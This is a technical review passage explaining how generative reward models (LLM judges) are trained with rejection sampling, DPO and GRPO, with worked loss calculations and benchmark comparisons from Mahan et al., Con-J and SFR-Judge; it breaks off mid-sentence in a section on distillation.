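# Training Generative Reward Models with Offline Reinforcement Learning, Tools and External Knowledge

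## Generative reward models and the two ways to train them

A generative reward model is a language model that evaluates answers by generating text. Given a question and one or more answers, it writes some reasoning about them and ends with a verdict or a score. Developers use that output to pick the best of several answers or to train the model that wrote them. Researchers often call the evaluating model a judge. The model that writes the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions.

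Since 2023, two lines of work have tried to make judges more accurate. One trains the judge on a fixed collection of sampled judgments, mostly with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The other lets the judge run code, search the web or look things up before it reaches a verdict.

After pretraining on large amounts of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives, which is not the same as answering a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a large pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Training the model to imitate good example answers fixes much of this. To improve the model further, developers have it produce its own answers and reinforce the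 better ones, so they need a way to tell which answers are better, which a reward model provides.

A program can check a mathematical answer against a known solution and check code by running tests, but most requests allow no such check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists creative writing, open-ended questions and long interactions with software as tasks where several outcomes may be valid. People can compare two answers to such a request, but not every answer that a training run produces. A reward model extends a limited set of human comparisons to new answers. Its scores remain a proxy for what the developers want, as Yang and colleagues point out, and a policy trained on them will also learn their mistakes.

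### Scalar and generative reward models

The older design is the scalar reward model. Developers take a language model and add a linear layer that turns its internal representation of the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word) into a single number, $r(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The training data consist of comparisons: a prompt, the answer that a person preferred, and the answer that lost. To connect numbers with comparisons, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

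$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the data, where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. If two answers receive rewards of 2 and 1, the formula gives the first a 73% chance of winning. Rewards of 7 and 6 give the same 73%, since only the difference matters. A scalar reward therefore ranks answers to the same prompt but has no fixed zero, so a score of 2 on one prompt may not mean the same as a score of 2 on another.

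A generative reward model needs no extra layer, because its verdict is ordinary text. Lambert reprints a widely used instruction from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The judge must weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, disregard the order and length of the answers, give a short explanation, and then output a letter for the better assistant or for a tie. The reasoning and verdict together are called the judgment trace.

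*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024) distinguishes a judge that outputs only a verdict from one that reasons first. Before any training as a judge, the paper's model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the labels of RewardBench, a standard benchmark, in 60.6% of cases without reasoning and 75.2% with it. The second figure is partly due to voting, since it uses the majority verdict over 32 sampled reasoning traces. Even so, the gap is a reason to train the trace as well as the final verdict. A written trace can also include calls to a program or a search engine, unlike a single numerical score.

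It is less clear that generative models are better reward models overall. According to Lambert, they tend to score lower than existing reward models on the usual tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, survey direct comparisons and find that generative models typically do better in some reasoning scenarios when both kinds start from the same base model, especially when selecting the best of several sampled solutions. These findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues hold the base model fixed and look at reasoning, where writing out the steps should help most, while Lambert describes the field's general tests, on which a scalar model may have had more or better data. In either case, generative models have the disadvantage of needing more computation, since they must produce a whole text where a scalar model needs one pass.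 Liu and colleagues cite work by Singhi and others in which spending the same computation on more candidate answers was more efficient than spending it on a generative judge.

Judges also differ in how many answers they consider at once. Pointwise judging scores each answer by itself, and pairwise judging picks the better of two. Listwise judging, as *EvoRS* (2026) defines it, ranks a whole set of answers or selects the top few. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, includes simple pointwise and listwise judges. Its pointwise judge outputs an integer from 1 to 10, and an answer receives a 5 if a program fails three times to find a number in the judge's output. Its listwise judge ranks four answers at a time, shuffled to offset any preference for a position, and the ranks are converted to scores from 4 for the best answer to 1 for the worst.

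The choice affects how much compute judging takes. For ten answers, a pointwise judge needs ten calls, a full set of pairwise comparisons needs 45, and a listwise judge needs one, though with a much longer input. *RewardAnything* (2025) cites these counts in favour of its own listwise method, and adds that pointwise scoring overlooks relative differences between answers. However, pairwise judging needs only nine comparisons to find a winner among ten answers if it uses a knockout tournament. Most human-labelled data also comes as pairs, so pairwise judging remains the usual setting for training.

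A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a numerical reward, so the judge's written verdict must be converted into a number. For a pointwise judge, a program extracts the score from the text, or uses the probability that the model assigns to "yes" when prompted to say whether the answer is good. For a pairwise judge, Mahan and colleagues compare each new answer with a fixed reference answer, estimate the probability $p$ that the new one wins (from token probabilities or from a vote over several traces), and use the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ as the reward. An answer with $p = 0.8$ receives a reward of about 1.39. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds equal the scalar reward of the new answer minus that of the reference answer.

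### Learning the trace from the verdict

Preference data contain a prompt, two answers and a label for the winner. That is enough to train a scalar model, which only has to predict the winner. A judge that reasons also has to explain its choice, but the data don't include the reasons the winner was preferred, so there is no correct reasoning trace for the judge to copy.

Developers can have a stronger model write the traces, or show the judge the right verdict and have it write a justification. Most later work builds on a third approach, which samples traces from the judge itself and checks only the final verdict against the human label. A trace counts as right if its verdict matches the label, and as wrong otherwise.

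This check is easy to run but crude. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so bad reasoning often gets the same mark as good reasoning. A judge that always picks the first answer also passes half the checks if the preferred answer comes first half the time. Over many cases, sound reasoning should pass more often than guessing, and every method below relies on this.

Three objectives use these marks to train the judge. In what follows, $c$ is a case (the prompt with its two answers), $t$ is a trace, and $\pi_\theta(t \mid c)$ is the probability that the judge, with weights $\theta$, generates $t$ given $c$.

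**Rejection sampling fine-tuning** keeps the right traces and trains on them by imitation. If $\mathcal{D}^+$ is the set of sampled traces with the right verdict, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,t)\sim \mathcal{D}^+}\big[\log \pi_\theta(t \mid c)\big]$$

The best-known form is STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which repeats a cycle of sampling traces, discarding the wrong ones and training on the rest.

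**DPO** uses them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it to train policies on preferred and rejected answers, but the mathematics is the same when the two texts are a right trace $t_w$ and a wrong trace $t_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(t_w \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t_w \mid c)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(t_l \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t_l \mid c)}\right)\right]$$

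The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from before training. Each logarithm, called a log-ratio, measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of a trace relative to that copy. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the copy.

The loss looks like the Bradley-Terry loss with the log-ratios in place of rewards, and that is how Rafailov and colleagues derived it. They start from the usual aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback: maximise the expected reward, minus $\beta$ times a measure of distance from the reference model (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). The best possible model for that aim has a known form,

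$$\pi^*(t \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(t \mid c)\, e^{r(c,t)/\beta}$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(c)$. Nobody can compute $Z(c)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible text. But it is the same for both traces of a case, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that anyone can evaluate from the probabilities of two given texts, without a separate reward model and without generating anything during training.

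**GRPO**, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics. It simplifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work on human feedback. PPO trains a second large model to estimate how much reward to expect, and reinforces whatever does better than the estimate. GRPO drops the second model. It samples a group of $G$ texts for the same prompt, gives each a reward $R_i$, and uses the group itself as the yardstick:

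$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ is positive for texts above the group's average and negative for those below. Training then maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|t_i|}\sum_{j=1}^{|t_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,j}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,j},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

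where $j$ runs over the tokens of a trace and $\rho_{i,j}$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model generated it. The clipping removes any incentive to move that ratio far from 1 in a single round. The last term again holds the model near the reference. In *DeepSeekMath* each question received 64 samples, and the model received one update before it sampled again.

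An example shows how differently the three treat the same evidence. In a pair of answers from Mahan and colleagues, the user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B names sharks, whales and dolphins. Suppose the label favours A and the judge samples four traces. Three cite the request for two species and end with A. The fourth cites B's detail as a strength and ends with B.

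Rejection sampling fine-tuning keeps the three traces that ended with A and makes each of them more probable. It discards the fourth, so the judge gets no training signal specific to the error of rewarding extra detail.

DPO trains on pairs of one right and one wrong trace. Only one of the four traces is wrong, so there are three such pairs. Before the first update the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the right trace has a log-ratio of +2 (it is about 7.4 times as probable as at the start) and the wrong one has a log-ratio of −1 (it is 37% as probable). With $\beta = 0.1$ the expression inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2 + 1) = 0.3$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3)$, about 0.55. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it would be the same if the right trace had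 a log-ratio of −1 and the wrong one −4, even though both traces would have become less probable.

For GRPO, the four rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.433 (dividing by four, not three, in the variance). Each right trace therefore gets an advantage of about +0.58, and the wrong one gets about −1.73. The rarer outcome in the group gets the advantage with the larger magnitude, so if the judge had been right once and wrong three times, the single success would have received about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

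*DeepSeekMath* puts such methods on a common footing by writing each update as a direction that makes a text more probable, multiplied by a coefficient. For the ocean case, with one DPO pair at the log-ratios above, the coefficients are these:

| Method | Each right trace used | The wrong trace |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | +1 | 0 |
| DPO (one pair) | +0.043 | −0.043 |
| GRPO (first update after sampling) | +0.58 | −1.73 |

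The sizes can't be compared across rows, since each method has its own learning rate and averages over traces and tokens in its own way. The DPO coefficient also shrinks as the gap between the two traces widens, so pairs the model already orders correctly count for less. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

If all four traces had ended with A, DPO would have had no losing trace to pair with a winning one, and the GRPO advantages would all have been zero. Imitation would still have trained on all four. If all four had ended with B, none of the three methods would have learned anything. Training data for judges therefore need cases that the judge gets right only some of the time, and sampling needs some randomness. Lambert mentions that people who run judges often set the sampling temperature to zero to get more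 consistent ratings. That setting would not work for collecting training traces, because all four would be identical and there would be no difference to learn from.

### Offline, iterative and online training

The two ways of training differ in when the traces are sampled, which the ocean example did not specify. In offline training, developers sample all traces beforehand and do not refresh them as the weights change. In online training, the current model keeps producing new traces, and each receives its reward as it appears. *DeepSeekMath* classifies rejection sampling fine-tuning and DPO as offline and GRPO as online, and most papers follow that usage.

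Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, describe it as "RL-free", but other papers class it as offline reinforcement learning. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of the two methods, calls it an offline RL approach, and *OffSeeker* (2026), a paper on research agents, calls it a widely used offline RL method. In the broader field, offline reinforcement learning means learning how to act from a fixed record of past actions, without trying new ones. DPO fits that description, and it pursues the same objective as reinforcement learning from human feedback. However, its loss includes no reward score and the model does not explore, though people usually associate both with reinforcement learning.

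For judges, DPO's lack of a reward is largely a formal difference, because every trace was already given a reward, right or wrong, before the traces were sorted into pairs. The lack of exploration is more serious. If no trace in the collection checks an arithmetic step, DPO has no example of such checking to reinforce, even if it would be useful. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* names limited exploration as a possible drawback of DPO's static data, and weighs it against the fact that DPO needs less computation and engineering.

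A fixed collection of traces also goes out of date. At the start, the traces show the judge's own habits and errors. As the weights change, the judge stops making some of those errors and begins to make new ones, which the collection does not cover. *DeepSeekMath* observed a similar pattern with imitation when it compared ordinary rejection sampling fine-tuning with a version that drew fresh samples from the current model. The two did about equally well early on, when the samples hardly differed, but the version with fresh samples did clearly better later.

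That experiment also shows that the loss and the source of the data are separate choices. Both imitation and DPO can run online. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO, in which the current model generates several responses at every step, a reward model scores them, and the DPO loss is applied to the pair made up of the best and the worst.

Iterative offline training falls between pure offline and fully online training. Developers sample a batch of traces, train on it, sample a new batch from the updated model, and train again. Each round is offline, but no batch gets very old. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole range with a single parameter, $s$, the number of weight updates between refreshes of the sampling model. Pure offline training has $s = \infty$, iterative training has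 a large but finite $s$, and fully online training has $s = 1$. The paper uses "semi-online" for settings that refresh more often than iterative training, such as every 5, 10 or 100 updates.

Their results suggest that a few refreshes recover most of what offline training loses. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 47.4% of the problems in the Math500 mathematics test before training and 53.7% after offline DPO. It solved 58.7% after online DPO, 58.1% after GRPO, and 58.9% after DPO with a refresh every 100 updates. The last score is within the margin of error of the other two. Because these models were learning to solve problems, the result is only a hypothesis for models that learn to judge.

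"Offline" also differs from "off-policy", although papers sometimes use the terms loosely. Off-policy data come from another model or a much older version of the same one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes an intermediate approach, in which the current model generates a batch of samples before DPO starts or resumes. The batch is offline because it stays fixed during training, but it is on-policy when training starts. Traces from a stronger commercial model are both offline and off-policy. The distinction matters for judges because a judge's own traces show mistakes it actually makes, while another model's traces may show mistakes the judge would never make.

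### Two models, two training runs

Work on this subject often involves training two models, the judge and the policy, and "offline" and "online" can describe the training of either. The notation is also confusing because $\pi_\theta$ in the formulas above stands for the model being trained. Textbooks call that model the policy, but when a judge is being trained, $\pi_\theta$ is the judge.

The choice between offline and online training for the judge is independent of the same choice for the policy. Mahan and colleagues train their judge with DPO on its own right and wrong traces, which is offline in each round. They note that the finished judge can then supply rewards for PPO or for an iterative or online preference method, in which case a judge trained offline would be used to train a policy online. *OffSeeker* trains its policy offline and does not train the judge. It has a model attempt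 research tasks several times, uses a strong language model to score the attempts, keeps the pairs with a clear difference in score, and trains the research model with DPO on about 21,000 of them. It uses offline training because online training is expensive for a model that works through long searches. In the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues on open-ended instructions, the policy learned online from a finished scalar reward model, which scored fresh answers throughout and did not change.

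The reward model can keep training as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a variant that trains the reward model further on the policy's latest outputs, with 10% older data mixed in, because an old reward model may no longer suit a policy that has changed. A judge can also be used without training the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N answers to a question and the judge picks one, without changing any weights.

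Anyone who claims that online training beats offline training therefore needs to specify which model was trained. Considerable evidence suggests that fresh samples help a policy, but a judge may not gain as much, because its task is narrower and, in the pairwise setting, its reward depends on a choice between two existing answers.

### Benchmarks and what their scores mean

Four sets of labelled comparisons recur in the literature on judges. Liu and colleagues describe RewardBench as the first comprehensive benchmark for reward models; it pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer and covers chat, harder chat, reasoning and safety. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect small errors and whether style affects its judgments. JudgeBench contains difficult pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) combines human preferences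 with questions whose answers a program can verify, and serves as a lower-compute proxy for a full run of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The basic score, also known as static accuracy, is the share of comparisons on which the reward model picks the labelled winner. Guessing gives 50%. A disagreement with the label is a mistake if the label records which answer is correct, but it may be a matter of taste if the label records a person's preference. A score of 100% is therefore not a sensible target on preference labels. Mahan and colleagues cite a finding from the MT-Bench paper that strong models agree with human preferences a little over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with one another.

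Static accuracy also differs from downstream quality, which is how good a policy's answers are after developers use the judge to train it or to select among its outputs. Liu and colleagues warn that improving one may not improve the other. For example, two judges that each get one comparison in ten wrong have the same accuracy but can affect training differently. If one errs at random, its errors largely average out over a long training run, but if the other errs whenever the worse answer is longer, a policy trained on its verdicts will learn to write longer answers.

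## 2024: training judges on their own correct and incorrect judgments

In September and October 2024, three research groups published papers on training judges with DPO, using pairs of one good and one bad judgment. Until then, most trained judges had learned by imitation, often from text that GPT-4 had written. Two of the groups had the judge generate both judgments in each pair and used the preference label to identify the good one. Both also trained a judge by imitation alone, so their results allow a comparison with DPO.

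### Imitation and contrast on the same data

Mahan and colleagues trained several versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as judges on two datasets. UltraFeedback contains 61,000 pairs of answers to general requests, labeled by an AI model. UltraInteract covers multi-step problems in mathematics, code and logic. They tested each judge on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on RewardBench, whose comparisons don't closely resemble either training set.

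Their simplest trained judge, GenRM, outputs a verdict without reasoning. If $v^*$ is the labelled winner of case $c$, training minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(v^* \mid c)$, which turns the language model into a classifier.

The other versions write a trace first, and they differ in where the trace comes from and what the training does with it. In rationalization, a model sees which answer won and explains why it is better. The judge then learns to write that explanation $r$ and the verdict without seeing the label, by minimising

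$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid c) - \log \pi_\theta(v^* \mid c, r)$$

STaR-SFT is rejection sampling fine-tuning on traces that the judge writes without a hint, and STaR-DPO applies DPO to pairs of correct and incorrect traces sampled the same way.

STaR-SFT and STaR-DPO both ran for three rounds. Mahan and colleagues split each dataset into three equal parts, sampled traces on one part, trained on them, and moved to the next part with the updated judge. They did not reuse traces from earlier rounds. This is iterative offline training, with new traces sampled from an updated judge only twice.

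On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the untrained model picked the labelled winner 52.25% of the time when it gave only a verdict, barely better than guessing, and 67.75% when it reasoned first. STaR-SFT scored 67.4%, so three rounds of training on its own correct traces didn't improve on the untrained model's reasoning. STaR-DPO scored 73.9%, and the scalar Bradley-Terry model and GenRM both scored about 73 to 74%.

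The reasoning judges' scores are majority votes over 32 sampled traces. With a single trace, STaR-DPO scored 72.1%. On data like its training data, a reasoning judge using 32 traces does about as well as a scalar model using one pass.

The reasoning judges did better on unfamiliar data, but only with the right training. The table gives each judge's accuracy in percent, after three rounds of training for those that were trained.

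| Judge | UltraFeedback training: held-out pairs | UltraFeedback training: RewardBench | UltraInteract training: held-out pairs | UltraInteract training: RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with reasoning | 67.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 77.8 |
| STaR-SFT | 67.4 | 77.1 | 80.1 | 72.0 |
| STaR-DPO | 73.6 | 82.6 | 90.2 | 79.2 |
| Rationalization | 73.2 | 69.5 | 90.8 | 58.2 |

The paper gives slightly different figures for some results. It puts STaR-DPO's UltraFeedback score at 73.9% in the main text and 73.6% in the appendix, and the untrained judge's RewardBench score at both 75.2% and 77.8%. STaR-DPO leads on RewardBench with either figure.

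After training on UltraFeedback, GenRM scored 78.9% on RewardBench, about three points below STaR-DPO. The difference was largest on safety questions, where STaR-DPO scored 91.0% and the best judge without reasoning scored 81.8%. After training on UltraInteract, the Bradley-Terry model scored around 94% on held-out UltraInteract pairs, ahead of STaR-DPO, but fell below the 50% expected from guessing on RewardBench's reasoning questions. It had probably learned features peculiar to UltraInteract. On the same reasoning questions, GenRM scored 70.8%, the untrained judge 76.6% and STaR-DPO 87.2%. STaR-DPO did slightly worse than the untrained judge on the non-reasoning questions, scoring 75.0% against 78.0%.

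STaR-DPO, which contrasts correct traces with wrong ones, beat STaR-SFT, which only imitates correct traces, by roughly 6 to 10 points in all four columns. Whether imitation helps on its own is less clear. The UltraFeedback results suggest that it adds nothing and that all of the gain comes from contrast. On UltraInteract, however, imitation raised held-out accuracy by 11 points, and contrast added another 10. The judge trained by imitation on UltraInteract also lost accuracy on RewardBench, so part of what it learned did not transfer.

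The results on the two datasets may differ because of their labels. When one answer contains an error, a judge that reaches the right verdict has often found the error, so training on its reasoning reinforces useful checking. When the label reflects taste, the right verdict is weaker evidence of good reasoning. Mahan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the results by round are consistent with it. On UltraInteract, STaR-SFT improved every time, from 75.0% to 79.2% and then 80.1%. On UltraFeedback, it peaked at 68.6% after one round and then declined slightly.

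### When the traces come from elsewhere

Rationalization uses the same imitation loss as STaR-SFT, yet it matched STaR-DPO on held-out pairs from both datasets. Imitation can therefore teach a judge a lot when the traces contain something the judge would not have produced without help. But on RewardBench, the score of the version trained on UltraInteract fell from 68.6% after one round to 58.2% after three, far below the untrained model.

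Mahan and colleagues suspect that the hinted explanations are off-policy, so the judge learns to reproduce them on familiar cases but writes something different on new ones, where the training no longer helps. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of a higher learning rate. They trained the rationalization judge with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and the other judges with $10^{-6}$, and a rate twenty times as high could damage a model's general abilities whatever text it learns from.

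They also ran STaR-SFT with first-round traces from stronger models. Starting from GPT-4's traces, the judge dropped to 62.9% on UltraFeedback, about five points below the untrained model. Two further rounds on its own correct traces raised that to 68.6% and then 71.7%, compared with 62.6% for a judge trained entirely on GPT-4's reasoning. It scored 78.3% on RewardBench. Imitating its own traces can therefore help a judge on UltraFeedback, although much of the gain here made up for the initial drop. With first-round traces from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, accuracy on UltraFeedback began at 70.5% and hardly changed, while accuracy on RewardBench fell from 77.1% to 63.4% over the three rounds. These results are too erratic to support a firm rule about teacher models.

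### Con-J and the use of hints

*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024), later retitled *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, made the same comparison with human labels and a different starting model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Its method is called Con-J, for contrastive judgments. The judge writes a short rationale followed by the number of the better answer.

For each case, Con-J samples eight judgments and forms up to four pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect judgment. A judgment without a clear preference counts as incorrect. When all eight reach the same verdict, repeated sampling gives no pair.

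Ye and colleagues get around this with hint-driven sampling. They prompt the model twice more, telling it once that the labelled winner is better and once that the loser is better, and ask for a rationale each time, so every case yields at least one contrastive pair. In the training data, each judgment comes after the original prompt, which contains no hint.

The loss combines DPO with imitation of the correct judgment:

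$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

DPO alone can let the correct judgment's probability fall, and the imitation term discourages this. But Ye and colleagues set its weight $\alpha$ to $10^{-6}$. In the ocean example, DPO's coefficient on the correct trace was 0.043, or 43,000 times as large. Unless their DPO coefficient was also tiny, the imitation term must have had almost no effect, and Con-J is in practice a DPO method.

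They trained it on about 120,000 human-labelled comparisons in text creation and 50,000 each in mathematics and code. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Text creation | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2-7B | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Imitation only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J without hinted pairs | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Scalar model, one answer at a time | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
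| GPT-4o, untrained for this task | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |

Imitation added 1 to 2 points, and Con-J added 8 to 22. This agrees with the UltraFeedback result and extends it to mathematics and code, where one might have expected imitation to help more, given the UltraInteract result. Con-J's lead over the scalar model was statistically significant only in text creation.

Ye and colleagues explain the weakness of imitation with an example. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" may be the correct judgment in one case, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped may be correct in another. A model trained to imitate both can lower its loss by learning their shared wording, without getting better at finding the errors. In a DPO pair, the shared wording appears in both the correct and the incorrect judgment and largely cancels out, so the main remaining difference is the choice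 of answer.

Imitation also mostly reinforces what the judge can already do. Suppose a judge samples eight traces for each of two cases, and gets the easy case right seven times and the hard case right once. Imitation trains on seven traces from the easy case and only one from the hard case, while DPO can form seven pairs from either case by matching each correct trace with each incorrect one.

The hinted pairs contributed 11 points in text creation and nearly 8 in mathematics. These gains are surprising because rationalization, which also trains on text from a model that knew the label, collapsed on RewardBench. Ye and colleagues trained a public version of Con-J on the open dataset Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, after removing prompts that also appeared in their tests. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from the untrained model's 44.8% to 79.6% on hard chat, from 73.6% to 88.0% on safety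 and from 69.0% to 87.1% on reasoning, and it stayed at 91.3% on ordinary chat.

The most likely explanation is that Con-J uses hints to generate both judgments in each pair. If knowing the verdict in advance makes a model write in an overconfident or one-sided way, the habit appears in both the winning and the losing judgment, so DPO does little to reinforce it. Rationalization, by contrast, trains the model to imitate the hinted text, including any such habits.

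By the same reasoning, pairing judgments from different models is risky. *FairJudge* (2026) takes the preferred judgment from a stronger teacher and the rejected one from the current judge or a weaker one. A judge can reduce its loss on such pairs by copying the teacher's style, because the two judgments differ in style whether or not their verdicts differ. *Think-J* (2025) trains a second model, a critic, to help build the pairs.

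### Right verdicts with bad reasons

Sorting traces by whether their verdicts are correct can reward reasoning unrelated to the verdict. In an example from Ye and colleagues, soldiers must lay a 2,000-metre line and average 350 metres a day for the first three days. The problem is to find how much they must lay on each of the remaining two days. One answer calculates $2000 - 350 \times 3$ as 1,400 and concludes 700 metres. The other gets 950 and concludes 475, which is correct. The trained judge described the first answer as straightforward and accurate and the second as slightly simplified but correct, then chose the second. Its verdict matched the label even though it had missed the arithmetic error that made the first answer wrong.

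To measure how common this is, Ye and colleagues saved the judge after training on 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 50,000 pairs and had GPT-4o rate its rationales. They dropped questions on which GPT-4o disagreed with the label. With more training, the rationales became more correct but agreed less often with the judge's verdicts. This mismatch is a problem for anyone who wants to use the rationales to check the judge. Ye and colleagues suspect that verdicts improve faster than rationales because the labels apply only to verdicts.

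Still, the untrained judge became more accurate when it read a trained judge's rationales before deciding. The best trained judge's rationales helped it about as much as GPT-4o's did.

Rationales also seem to protect a judge from misleading data. Ye and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems in which the preferred answer is correct and the other is wrong, and planted a false clue in part of the training set. In one version, GPT-4o rewrote the correct answer in everyday language and the wrong one in formal mathematical language. In the other, they appended GPT-4o's restatement of the correct answer to the original, which made it longer without adding information. A judge could then score well in training by preferring casual or long answers.

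They tested the judges on unmodified problems and on problems with the clue reversed, so that a judge relying on the clue would choose wrongly. Con-J was more robust than the scalar model. It also did significantly better on the reversed problems than a version that gave verdicts without rationales, once more than 20% of the training pairs contained the format clue or more than 33% contained the length clue. The two versions did about equally well on unmodified problems.

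This result seems at odds with the large gain Mahan and colleagues saw when their untrained model reasoned before judging. Ye and colleagues suggest that the mathematical answers already contain their working, so the judge gains less from writing its own. If so, the trace improved robustness rather than ordinary accuracy in this experiment.

They also offer a theoretical argument for that robustness. A biased label directly affects the verdict but only weakly affects the words of the rationale, so a model that must predict both has to keep features that do more than reproduce the bias. But the argument assumes a loss that trains the model to imitate the whole judgment, and Con-J's training barely uses such a loss. The experiment supports the claim better, although its biases were artificial and all its problems were mathematical. Ye and colleagues leave open whether resistance to bias explains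 Con-J's lead over the scalar model on real data.

### A larger and more varied set of pairs

Wang, Xu and colleagues at Salesforce applied DPO to judges on a much larger scale in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (2024). They used 680,000 training examples to train the SFR-Judge models, which have 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters, to compare two answers, rate a single answer and classify an answer.

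The training set combines three kinds of DPO pair. In a critique pair, both judgments contain written reasoning followed by a verdict, as in STaR-DPO. A standard-judgment pair contains only verdicts. This focuses training on the verdict, which is only a small part of the text DPO trains on in a critique pair. In a response-deduction pair, the judge sees an evaluation and has to reconstruct the answer that received it, which is meant to teach it what good and bad answers look like.

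According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, the training adds an imitation loss to DPO, as Con-J does. The survey reports an average accuracy of about 81% on pairwise comparisons.

Wang and colleagues tested the judges on 13 benchmarks: seven with pairwise comparisons, four with single ratings and two with classification. In their abstract, they claim the best performance on 10 of the 13, ahead of GPT-4o and specialised judges. Even the 8-billion-parameter judge beat GPT-4o on the pairwise benchmarks. They also found the judges robust to the order and length of answers. According to Salesforce, two of its models were the first generative judges to pass 90% on RewardBench.

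These results show that DPO works for judges of several sizes and on more than one kind of task, but they are weaker evidence about why it works. The Salesforce judges differ from earlier ones in the loss, the amount of data, the mix of tasks and the kinds of pair, so a better score alone doesn't show that contrast caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues provide more relevant evidence with an ablation, a test that removes one ingredient at a time. They found that training only on correct examples did worse than training on preferences, in line with both other papers.

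Atla, a company that sells AI evaluators, adopted the Salesforce approach and published its own comparison, *Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator*. A judge trained by imitation alone overfitted its training data, scored below the untrained model, and wrote worse critiques. This is a vendor's account of its own models, but STaR-SFT showed the same kind of failure on RewardBench after training on UltraInteract.

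In every 2024 paper that compared the two directly, training a judge only to imitate correct judgments worked less well than training it to contrast correct judgments with incorrect ones. Imitation can still be useful. Self-Taught Evaluators (August 2024), for example, relies on imitating correct traces for synthetic comparisons.

### Whether to discard traces with wrong verdicts

Unlike STaR-SFT and STaR-DPO, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, trained the judge to imitate traces with wrong verdicts as well as correct ones. They report that training on all traces, whether or not the verdict matched the human label, gave better results than aggressive filtering. The evidence is thin, a single sentence in an appendix without figures, but the result is plausible given who wrote the traces.

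Zhang and colleagues trained a judge from Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model without instruction training. The training traces came from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, rather than from the judge itself. This is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and filtering has a different role there than in self-training.

Consider a judge that imitates every trace it writes, right or wrong. The average direction of the first update is

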